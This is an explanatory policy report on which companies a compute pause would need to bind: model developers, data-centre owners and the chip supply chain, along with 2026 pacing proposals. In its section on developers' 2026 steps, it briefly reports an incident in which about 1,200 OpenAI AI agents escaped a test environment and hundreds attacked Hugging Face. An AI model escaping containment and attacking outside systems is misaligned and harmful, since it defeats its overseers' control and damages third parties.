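# Who a compute pause would have to cover: model developers, data-centre builders and chip makers

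## What a compute pause is and what its scope must settle

A compute pause is a temporary limit on the computing power that companies use to train artificial intelligence (AI) models, or on the growth of that power. Its advocates want time for safety research, or for governments to write rules, before more capable systems arrive. They disagree about whether it should cover only the companies that train models, or also those that build and run data centres and those that design and make the chips.

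If OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers of AI models, stopped training larger models while NVIDIA, the largest designer of AI chips, kept shipping them and Microsoft kept building data centres, the pause would cover little beyond the two developers' own largest training runs. Both could still sell access to their existing models and run smaller experiments. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, which also train large models, would have made no commitment to pause. Hardware would also keep arriving in great quantity. NVIDIA made $89 billion from data-centre sales in a single quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026). In the third quarter of that year, the combined capital expenditures of Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle were $230 billion, 118% more than a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that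 explain the state of AI* (2026).

Whether this counts as a pause depends on its aim. It may well stop these two companies from building a more capable model this year, but it does little to stop the world's capacity to build one from growing.

### Compute, training and the stock of chips

A developer needs data, algorithms and computing power to make a model. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and finished models because they are information, but chips are physical objects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why computing power is easier to regulate than the other inputs: large installations are detectable, an owner can shut users out of them, their capacity is easy to measure, and a handful of companies dominate the main steps of chip production. Proposals for a pause rely on these properties, though which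 ones depends on the proposal's scope.

*Compute* here means the processing power that trains or runs AI models. A training run is usually measured in floating-point operations, or *FLOP*, which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, the largest known run was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A FLOP count doesn't show how long a job took, because a developer can reach the same total with many chips in a few weeks or with fewer chips over many months. A limit in FLOP therefore restricts the size of a particular job, while a limit on the number of chips restricts how fast anyone can do such jobs.

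*Training* sets or changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. *Inference* runs the finished model, for instance to answer a customer's question. Later adjustment of a finished model also changes its parameters, so it counts as training. A company can use much of the same hardware for both training and inference. OpenAI divided its compute in 2025 about evenly between inference and research and training combined, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024, most of OpenAI's research and development compute went to research and experiments rather than the final training of models. A rule against very large training runs would directly stop only part of the research and training half of OpenAI's compute use.

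To add up chips of different makes, analysts convert them into *H100-equivalents*, named after the NVIDIA chip that was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of chips. By this method, a million of Google's TPU v7 chips count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is based on specifications, which can differ from actual performance. It is also a poor guide to inference, which depends heavily on memory and on the links between chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the world's AI compute grew 2.6 times in one year by the 8-bit measure, but 4.6 times for the work of running AI agents. Under a hardware limit written in H100-equivalents, the capacity to run models can therefore grow much faster than the H100-equivalent count.

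*Installed compute* is all the AI chips already in place, and yearly production is what the chip makers add to it. By the end of 2025 they had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. Some 16 million of these were probably in operation, assuming, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) does, that a chip takes three months from sale to use. With a lag of six months, the figure falls to about 12 million. About two thirds of the computing power sold by then had been sold during 2025. A halt to production in January 2025 would therefore have prevented most of the total, while a halt a year later would have left all of it in place.

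### Three things a pause can limit

A pause can limit the size of training runs, the use of existing data centres, or the growth of hardware. Proposals often use "pause" without distinguishing between these, although each binds a different kind of company.

| What the pause limits | A rule of this kind | Companies it binds | What carries on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of training runs | No training run above a set number of FLOP | Model developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Inference, smaller runs, data-centre construction, chip production |
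| Use of existing data centres | No operator may let a large set of chips work on a run above the limit | Data-centre operators, such as Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and CoreWeave | Inference and other permitted work, data-centre construction, chip production |
| Growth of hardware | No new large data centres, or no new AI chips | Data-centre builders, and chip designers and manufacturers such as NVIDIA and TSMC | Everything that installed chips can do, including the training of larger models |

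The halt to hardware in the bottom row does not include a halt to training. Epoch AI points out that companies "can research and train new models with a fixed amount of compute". If NVIDIA stopped shipping chips tomorrow, a developer could still use more of the existing chips in a single training run, or run it for longer.

Some companies fall into several categories. Google trains models, runs data centres, rents them out to others and designs its own chips. SpaceXAI trains models and has also leased one of its large data centres to Anthropic, a competitor. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. A rule that binds "AI companies" doesn't settle which of these activities it covers, so a drafter does better to name the activity, whether that is training a model, operating a data centre, building one or selling chips.

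A rule can bind one company in order to limit what another does. The campaign group PauseAI wants an international ban on building superintelligent AI, and its *Building the Pause Button* proposes enforcing a pause through the chip supply chain. To stop large training runs, it would, among other measures, require chip designers to ship firmware (the low-level software that operates a chip) that lets the chip work only for licensed users. That would put a heavy duty on NVIDIA without reducing its output. Asking whether a pause should cover chip makers therefore means asking both whether they must produce less and whether they must help police what others do with their products. Someone can sensibly answer no to the first question and yes to the second. Similarly, a data-centre operator might have to report a customer's training run while remaining free to build as many data halls as it can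 afford.

### The open letter of March 2023

The best-known call for a pause covered only training runs. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on "all AI labs" to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter had more than 27,000 signatures by early May of that year. It called for the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors", and said governments should impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly.

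Nothing in the letter would bind chip makers or data-centre builders. Hardware comes up twice. The signatories asked for "oversight and tracking" of large pools of computing power, as one item on a list of institutions that developers and policymakers should build. They also quoted, with approval, an OpenAI statement that the most advanced efforts might at some point agree to "limit the rate of growth of compute used for creating new models". That limit would apply only to the compute that goes into new models, so the number of chips in the world could have kept rising.

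A week later the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) made explicit how narrow the request was. The pause would apply to "a very small pool of actors", would not affect systems already on the market, and could take the form of a ceiling on the computation in a training run. This scope was defensible for a six-month pause in 2023, because few organisations could train such a model and everybody knew who they were. But Epoch AI estimates that the computing power chip makers added each quarter grew about sixfold over that year. The institute argued that six months was too short for others to catch up, but did not discuss how much more hardware the labs would have had when they resumed.

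The appeals of 2026 ask for more formal mechanisms. In one petition, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, over 1,200 employees of leading AI companies urged Washington to back an international framework that could slow development. Such a framework would still have to name the companies it covers.

### Four tests for a proposed scope

The following sections assess every scope on four points: whether it keeps training below the limit for as long as the pause lasts, how large a jump follows when the pause ends, whether anyone can check compliance, and what lawful use of AI is lost.

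The scope of a pause has to work for as long as the pause lasts. A limit that covers every relevant developer at the start may miss several by the end, because chips multiply and training methods improve. The 2023 letter set its limit at GPT-4, a level that only a few organisations could then reach. Epoch AI's median estimates gave OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic more than a million H100-equivalents each by the end of 2025. With a million, according to Epoch AI, a single lab could carry out dozens of GPT-4-scale runs at the same time. *Algorithmic progress*, the improvement in methods that lowers the compute needed for a given capability, also continues wherever research continues, so a fixed number of FLOP can train a more capable model each year.

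The jump at the end comes from a *compute overhang*, which is computing power that builds up while training is limited and that developers can use at once when the limit lifts. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If the whole stock grows at this rate and no chips wear out, a pause that leaves hardware alone ends with about 1.6 times the initial stock after six months, 2.5 times after one year and nearly 16 times after three. If chip makers may keep producing, but no faster than on the day the pause began, the stock still reaches about 1.9 times its initial size after one year and almost four times after three. Only a complete stop to new chips holds it level. A proposal for "limiting the growth of hardware" therefore has to say whether it caps chip production or ends it.

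These multiples are a rough guide to the jump. Customers will be using many of the new chips for inference, and a developer that resumes training cannot take them all over at once. On the other hand, three years of algorithmic progress would let developers get more out of each chip. The growth trend may also change. Epoch AI sees some signs of slower growth, but they are too weak to be statistically significant, and Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, report an Epoch AI projection that the world's AI chips will increase from about 20 million to about 200 million by the end of 2028.

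Compliance with a ban on new data centres would be easier to check than compliance with a ceiling on the size of training runs, because a large construction site is hard to hide, while what the chips in a finished data centre are computing can't be seen from outside. PauseAI lists ten methods of verification from the research literature, including satellite images, monitoring of power use, customs data, inspections and reporting by the chips themselves, and concedes that each has gaps. Outsiders currently know rather little, even about how much compute a lab has. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for Google DeepMind's compute at the end of 2025 runs from about 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, and that estimate doesn't cover how the lab used it.

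Limiting hardware tends to block more lawful uses of AI than capping very large training runs, which leaves nearly all present uses untouched. Hardware limits affect many users besides the companies that worry advocates of a pause. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta's AI lab and xAI (now SpaceXAI) together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest probably goes to smaller developers and openly available models, and to work in biology, robotics, image and sound generation, and the systems that choose what people see on Instagram. Sastry and colleagues warn that poorly scoped controls on compute can damage privacy and the economy and concentrate power, and they recommend exempting small-scale AI computing and all non-AI computing. Even with that exemption, a stop to chip production would leave a hospital's image-analysis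 service and a frontier lab bidding against each other for the same fixed stock of chips.

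## Finding out who controls training compute

Companies in at least four countries help make AI training chips. One Dutch company makes the machines that print the chips' finest circuits, and one Taiwanese company makes most of the processors. The other stages involve more companies, including three big makers of memory, a handful of chip designers, and a long list of server assemblers and data-centre owners. If a government applied a compute pause at the start of this chain, it would have the fewest companies to deal with, but the pause would take the longest to affect anyone's training.

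### From the lithography machine to the training run

Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, which include the B300, supplied most of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025.

A lithography machine projects the circuit patterns of a B300 onto a silicon wafer, layer by layer, and the finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only manufacturer of EUV machines, according to International Business Times Australia's *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026). ASML's *Annual Report 2025* lists 48 EUV machines sold that year. In the third quarter of 2026 ASML sold 17, for about €240 million each, judging by the revenue given in Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). ASML (2026) put its capacity for 2026 at around 65 standard EUV machines and plans 30% more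 for 2027. It still expects demand to exceed its output in 2027 and 2028.

ASML warns in its annual report that it depends on "a limited number of critical suppliers of single-source key components". The best known is Carl Zeiss SMT, a German company that makes the optics for ASML's machines. According to a post on longform.social, ASML concedes in the report that it could not carry on its business if Zeiss failed to maintain or expand production. Nobody could replace either company during a pause of a few years, since ASML itself spent about two decades turning EUV light from a research project into a production tool.

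ASML's machines go mostly to chip plants in Taiwan and South Korea. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the B300's processors, produces about 90% of the world's most advanced wafers. Building a new advanced chip plant takes four to five years, including permits, according to an Epoch AI analysis of lead times. A major upgrade of an existing plant takes about two years, because ASML needs 12 to 18 months to deliver a machine, and engineers then have to install it and raise the share of working chips. These figures are based on experienced companies such as TSMC, so a newcomer would probably need longer.

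A processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. Three companies make HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. By the end of 2025, memory accounted for about two thirds of the component cost of AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). All three makers have effectively sold out, and the shortage will probably last through 2027. Large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines, including the EUV machines. Even customers with that much money still have to wait, which suggests that replacing any of the three makers would take years.

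TSMC then sets the processor and the memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon that carries the dense wiring between them. TSMC calls this method CoWoS and essentially controls the world's capacity for it, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip components. This step, known as packaging, has grown fastest. Analysts put TSMC's CoWoS capacity at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. No other company has shown that it can expand this fast.

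NVIDIA designs the chip, orders the components and sells the product, but manufactures none of these parts. In 2025 four American designers, NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon, used over 90% of CoWoS capacity, by one Epoch AI estimate. Another estimate puts their share at 80–85% after TSMC's expansion. NVIDIA is by far the largest of the four. Its share of the world's HBM consumption rose from roughly 45% at the start of 2024 to over 75% at the end of 2025.

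Google and Amazon design their chips with outside help. Broadcom is Google's long-standing partner for the TPU, and Amazon has worked with Marvell and Alchip on its Trainium chips, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the component estimates. Broadcom earns revenue by delivering TPUs to Google, which uses most of them itself, so a rule on *selling* AI chips would cover Broadcom but might not cover Google. A rule on *designing* them would have to specify whether it covers design partners.

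The finished B300 usually goes to a server assembler, such as Foxconn, Quanta, Dell or Supermicro. Assembly is the least concentrated step and the hardest at which to track chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that chip vendors record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be an assembler rather than the company that will run the hardware. The vendors' accounts alone therefore can't show where a chip ended up.

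The server then goes to a data centre. CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, reported in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by the end of that year it said installation took weeks. A new data centre normally takes one to two years to build, although xAI (now SpaceXAI) finished the first phase of its Colossus site in 122 days. The last link in the chain is the developer, such as OpenAI, whose engineers decide what the chips compute. A developer can be replaced without building a factory. xAI, for example, was founded in 2023 and carried out the largest known training run within about two years.

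The shares below are estimates, except for ASML's.

| Step | Main companies | Countries | Latest share | Time to build a replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML, with optics from Zeiss | Netherlands, Germany | All | About two decades in ASML's own case |
| Advanced processors | TSMC | Taiwan | About 90% of advanced wafers | 4–5 years for a new plant, about 2 for a major upgrade |
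| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | Nearly all, between the three | Probably years |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | Nearly all CoWoS capacity | TSMC nearly doubled its own capacity in 2025 |
| Chip design | NVIDIA, Google (with Broadcom), AMD, Amazon | United States | 80–85% of CoWoS capacity | Rivals already exist |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta, Dell, Supermicro and others | Taiwan, United States | Split among many | Rivals already exist |
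| Data-centre ownership | Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle | United States | 71% of AI compute | 1–2 years, four months at the fastest |
| Model development | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceXAI | United States | Under half of AI compute in use | About two years in xAI's case |

### Who owns the installed chips, and who uses them

The companies that own AI chips are mostly not the ones known for their models. At the end of 2025, five American hyperscalers (companies that build and run very large data centres) owned 71% of the world's AI compute, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone held about a quarter, roughly 5 million H100-equivalents. Almost 4 million of these came from its own TPUs. Meta owned about a tenth, leaving a little over a third of the world total for Microsoft,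 Amazon and Oracle together. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, less than any of the largest American hyperscalers. Nearly a quarter belonged to everyone else, including SpaceXAI and smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave.

These are all estimates, and a regulator would need better ones. Epoch AI starts from chip vendors' reported sales, then uses analysts' figures and press reports to divide the chips among buyers. The Chinese share leaves out smuggled chips and any capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. No owner's total includes chips that the vendors have not yet sold. The estimates also go out of date quickly. If the world's stock has kept growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year, it has roughly doubled since the end of 2025, and the ownership figures miss about half of today's AI compute.

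Some of the largest users of compute rent it from other companies. Epoch AI's median estimates of the compute used by each developer at the end of 2025 are 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's AI lab and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. OpenAI, probably the largest user among the developers, rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google.

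Some model developers rent very large amounts of compute. Epoch AI estimates that an Amazon campus in Indiana provided Anthropic with around 500,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about 40% of the compute Anthropic used. A rule that bound Amazon would therefore affect a good part of Anthropic's training, even if it didn't name Anthropic. Anthropic also leases the whole Colossus 1 data centre and part of its successor from SpaceXAI, for up to $15 billion a year.

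The developer decides what to train, but the owner of the chips can withdraw them, so a pause could stop a training run through either company. Covering only one could leave a gap. If OpenAI promised to stop large training runs, Microsoft could rent the freed chips to someone else. If Microsoft refused to host large runs, OpenAI could turn to Oracle, CoreWeave, Amazon or Google, all of which have contracts with it.

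The owners also do most of the investing. In May 2026 Epoch AI expected the world's capital spending on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion that year, almost 1% of world output. The five hyperscalers spent $230 billion in the third quarter, an annual rate of $920 billion, which is consistent with that forecast, although their totals include some spending unrelated to AI. For comparison, OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If a developer paused, the builders would lose some demand but would still have many other customers and many uses of their own.

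This balance may shift. OpenAI and Anthropic probably used 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and their share was growing. In a simple case from Epoch AI, their combined share starts at 20% and grows by a third each year, reaching about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. This is an illustration rather than a forecast, and it assumes that someone keeps financing the growth. If something like it happened, a rule that named a few developers would cover far more of the world's compute than it would today. Both companies are also reportedly interested in owning more of their hardware, and might do so by then.

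### Companies with several roles

Google does nearly everything in the compute supply chain except make the chips. It says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business and the rest to DeepMind and other internal uses, such as choosing content and advertisements. Anthropic is both a large customer of Google and a competitor. Google also rents capacity from SpaceX, the parent company of SpaceXAI.

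Google is hard to cover with a rule written for only one of its several roles. DeepMind used about 1.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, while Google as a whole probably had around 4 million in operation. Google could therefore more than double DeepMind's compute without buying any chips, if it was willing to take capacity from its cloud customers and other products. A cap on the hardware Google may buy would not prevent this. Neither would a cap on the chips it may rent out, which might even encourage it.

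Microsoft builds data centres and rents them to developers, above all to OpenAI, in which it is a major investor. Its own AI division trains large models, though Epoch AI judges the labs at Google and Meta to be much further advanced. Microsoft also designs AI chips, but in far smaller numbers than Google or Amazon, according to Epoch AI. It rents some of its capacity from smaller cloud companies and then rents it out again. One company then owns the chips, Microsoft controls access to them, and a third company decides what they compute. A duty on the data-centre owner would therefore fall on the company that may know least about the training run.

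Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud service. OpenAI gets part of the revenue but doesn't operate the hardware, and Epoch AI guesses that counting this hardware would raise OpenAI's compute by around 25%. Anyone writing a rule that measures developers by the compute they use has to decide which company these chips count towards.

NVIDIA designs chips but owns comparatively little of the compute they provide. Four or five customers have accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the ownership estimates. NVIDIA has also invested in CoreWeave, which buys its chips and rents them to OpenAI. In addition, NVIDIA publishes its own models under the name Nemotron. A pause that covered NVIDIA only as a chip designer would leave it free to finance data centres and train models. A pause that covered "model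 developers" would also, perhaps unintentionally, bind NVIDIA if it had no size threshold.

Amazon does the same things as Google, but its lab is less advanced. Meta trains models, designs some chips and owns a large stock of them, but it has no cloud business and recently began renting capacity from others.

Legal ownership is even more complicated. Outside investors hold stakes in some of SpaceXAI's data centres and will hold one in Hyperion, a very large site that Meta is building. Other owners have pledged their chips as security for loans. CoreWeave raised $2.3 billion this way as early as 2023 (Vipra and Myers West, 2023, *Computational Power and AI*). If a pause left such a borrower without customers, it might default, and the chips could pass to a lender that wasn't on any list of AI companies. Epoch AI can assign ownership informally for research, but a legal rule needs to keep covering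 the hardware when it changes owners.

Vipra and Myers West also point out that cloud companies have strong reasons to keep AI development large in scale, because they have already paid for enormous amounts of hardware. Microsoft or Amazon would be policing a pause that reduces its own rental income. A pause could still be applied through these companies, but this conflict of interest is a reason not to rely on their word alone.

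### Which steps suit a rule best

A step is useful for a pause if few companies control it, outsiders can see what those companies are doing, customers have no substitute, and restricting it affects training soon. The order below gives the most weight to the last two conditions, because a rule does little for a pause of a year or two if customers can evade it or if it takes effect after the pause ends.

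| Rank | Step | Concentration | Ease of detection | Substitutes | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data-centre owners | Five own 71% | Sites easy to see, workloads not | Smaller and foreign operators | Days, for chips already in use |
| 2 | TSMC | One company | A few very large plants | Samsung and Intel, on a small scale | About 2–7 months |
| 3 | Memory makers | Three companies | A few very large plants | None of comparable size | About 2–5 months |
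| 4 | Chip designers | Four take most of the packaging | Orders traceable at TSMC, single chips not | One another | Up to about 3 months |
| 5 | Model developers | Five use under half | Hard to see from outside | Anyone who can rent enough chips | Days |
| 6 | ASML | One company | A few dozen machines a year | None for EUV | At least 1 year, several for a large effect |
| 7 | Server assemblers | Many companies | Scattered | One another | Weeks to months |

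When a rule applies to a step that makes hardware, the delay is the time until fewer new chips start work. Only owners and developers can stop a training run on chips already installed, so stopping such runs and also slowing the growth of compute requires rules for at least two steps.

The delays for TSMC and the memory makers follow from the manufacturing schedule. TSMC makes the processor about 16 weeks before the chip ships and packages it about 8 weeks before, according to Epoch AI. The memory has to be ready in time for packaging. Installation then takes from a few weeks to three months. If TSMC stopped packaging AI chips, the last ones would come into use two to five months later. If it stopped making the processors but packaged those already finished, new chips would keep coming into use for up to seven months.

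TSMC ranks above NVIDIA because the designers compete for the same limited supplies. If the United States capped only NVIDIA's output, NVIDIA's unused share of TSMC's packaging and of the world's HBM would be available to Google, AMD, Amazon and Broadcom's other customers. They couldn't use all of it at once, since they would need more boards, networking equipment and software, and many developers have written their code for NVIDIA's chips. But the extra chips they did make would offset part of the cut. A cap at TSMC would cover every designer's advanced chips. The main gap would be China's own chip industry, which works without EUV machines.

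Advanced chip plants are also harder to hide than chips, which are small, valuable and number in the millions. Epoch AI cites an estimate that smugglers shipped over 100,000 NVIDIA chips to China in 2024 in breach of American export controls. Plants also keep records of their customers, and a government with access to TSMC's order books could see how many AI processors each designer had ordered.

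Lithography machines look ideal by the same standard, but timing is a weakness. ASML ships a few dozen EUV machines a year, two customers accounted for 38% of its sales in 2025, and it already needs export licences for every EUV system. A worked example shows the problem with timing.

If a ban stopped ASML from delivering EUV machines on 1 January 2027, the machines delivered the day before would still need 6 to 12 months of installation and adjustment before they ran well, going by Epoch AI's lead times. Chips made with them would ship about four months later and then have to be installed in a data centre. The ban would therefore not reduce the number of new chips starting work until some time between the end of 2027 and the middle of 2028. A ban on new orders would take even longer to have an effect, because ASML has already taken orders for delivery in 2028.

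Even in mid-2028, the effect of a ban on new EUV machines would be small at first, because chip plants would keep the machines they have and ASML sells upgrades that let those machines process more wafers. AI chip designers could also expand at other customers' expense. In 2025 the four largest used only about 12% of the world's advanced wafers, while most of the rest went into phones, computers and networking equipment. If they outbid those buyers for all of it, they could in principle make about eight times as many processors without more EUV machines, although they would run short of memory and packaging long before that. Their share of the wafers is also rising as newer chips such as NVIDIA's Rubin move to TSMC's more advanced production lines. Even so, a ban on new machines would take several years to become the main limit on AI chips.

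This delay could be shorter for memory, which is already scarce. Memory makers accounted for 46% of ASML's equipment revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and a halt to deliveries would hold back new HBM lines sooner than processors. Governments could also shorten the delay by restricting servicing. The Netherlands has done this for some equipment in China, where ASML needs permission to repair machines or supply spare parts, according to Vipra and Myers West. Withholding service from the EUV machines in Taiwan and South Korea would reduce output as they broke down, so the effect would not depend on a shortage of new machines. But it would also harm the phone and computer makers that use most of the wafers, so it is a drastic way to limit the fraction used for AI.

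A data-centre rule would avoid this delay because the B300s are already installed and the operator controls customers' accounts. If the law forbade training runs above a certain size, Microsoft or Oracle could cut off a customer's access to the chips the day it came into force, provided they knew what the customer was running.

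## Checking whether limits on model developers alone would hold

A *developer-only pause* would bind the companies that train models and leave chip production and data-centre construction free. Part of its appeal is that developers know what they are running, whereas Microsoft and Oracle may not know what their customers are running. It would also disrupt other users of AI less than a pause of any other scope. Developers took several voluntary steps of this kind in 2026, but all were milder than an industry-wide pause on training, and none limited how many chips anyone could buy.

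### What the developers did and proposed in 2026

The employees' petition of that summer, *Pacing the Frontier*, was the broadest and least specific appeal. The AI blogger thezvi reprints the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories asked for "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, but didn't mention chips, data centres or a limit on training. They wanted the option to slow down later and did not ask for a slowdown now.

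The signatories also disagreed about the tools. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that he didn't know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. We can therefore infer little from a signature on this petition about which companies the signatory would want a pause to cover.

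OpenAI stopped some of its training after an accident in July, when about 1,200 of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. It paused reinforcement learning and work on its next model, Astra, and slowed other development, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight. (In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and the developer strengthens whatever earned a high score.) OpenAI also held back its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more safety tests, according to Rodriguez (2026) in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*. Outside testers told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and Rodriguez writes that OpenAI released it anyway. Throughout the pause, OpenAI kept its access to the chips and could use them for other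 work.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wanted the whole industry to slow down, though he wrote that this "does not mean halting model training or technical progress" (Amodei, 2026). His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, sets out three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. According to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express, this last step has four levels, ranging from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

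The second essay, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), was published on 30 November and turned this into an outline for legislation. It still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Its five principles would require risk assessments, independent testing, resident evaluators, a waiting period before a new model may help build its successors, and safety standards that rise with a model's capabilities. The waiting period would initially be 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen it. The law would apply to companies developing models at or near the frontier, according to a summary by the Japanese outlet Mynavi News (*Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*, 2026). *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests a much longer wait of perhaps nine months.

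Both essays mention hardware, chiefly as something to keep from China. The September essay has three paragraphs on chips, by the New Indian Express's count. In it, Amodei wants the United States to slow down and to widen its lead over China through export controls. In the second essay he again supports "holding the line on export controls", and thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* lists three bills that Amodei backs: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Within the United States, he would rather let an agency block the training or use of a dangerous model than cap the computing power behind it, according to the summary in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an otherwise hostile opinion piece. Under his five principles, NVIDIA could sell American developers as many chips as it could make.

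Anthropic also announced that it had moved the *pretraining* of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, from November to January. It wanted the delay of at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and protect its parameters from theft. It also began testing a 14-day wait after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, the model may help with safety and security research but not with making later models more capable. Smaller-scale research continued during the pretraining delay, and Amodei concedes that this research will make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI system may become, which would also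 apply to models rather than chips.

| Step | Companies it binds | What it limits | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' petition | None | Nothing yet | None stated |
| OpenAI's summer pauses | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and its biggest training run | A few weeks |
| Anthropic's delay | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic's trial wait | Anthropic | Use of a new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days per model |
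| Amodei's proposed law | US frontier developers | The same use, plus any model an agency blocks | 60–90 days per model at first; a block lasts until the model meets the standard |

### Whether developers would keep to a pause

Anthropic's delay shows how hard such a step is to check. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reported the news on the forum LessWrong, where one commenter asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would now spend the time and compute on post-training, the later adjustment of a pretrained model. That would be part of a normal cycle and hardly a pause.

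Outsiders can't check whether Anthropic delayed pretraining. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. Anthropic probably did delay something, because it had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. But it released two new models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, in the month when pretraining would otherwise have begun, so customers and investors could see no gap in its products.

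Resident evaluators are the most promising remedy because, with an employee's access, they could look up which jobs the chips are running, which a satellite can't show. According to thezvi, companies have given evaluators narrower access than they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. An evaluator inside Anthropic also learns nothing about a company that has admitted no evaluators.

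The other difficulty is competition. Rodriguez argues that each week a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over its customers, investors and researchers. In 2025, OpenAI revised its safety framework to say that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Amodei calls six weeks a "very substantial" delay when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. By that reckoning, if one company stopped alone for a year, the pause would be several times as long as its lead.

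A preprint by KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, described in The New Indian Express, models the problem as a race between two players. Their choices depend on the gap between them, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control of AI and their uncertainty about whether there is a prize at all. For some values of these factors, both would rather pause, but each fears that the other will carry on. Inspections could solve that problem. For other values, the leader pauses while the laggard races to catch up, and inspections would only confirm this. Stopping the laggard would then require a binding rule or a change in its beliefs about the danger.

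American developers may not be free to agree on a pause among themselves. Holland & Knight warn that a court could treat such an agreement as competitors restricting output or slowing innovation, which the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids. An exemption for joint research gives only partial protection, so a voluntary pause by several companies would probably need a new exemption or at least the government's involvement. Amodei prefers regulation of all American frontier developers because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily", as The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes him. The magazine objects that the burden would fall hardest on new companies and protect Anthropic from them. That objection is fair for costly audits but much weaker for a ceiling on training so high that only the largest companies could reach it.

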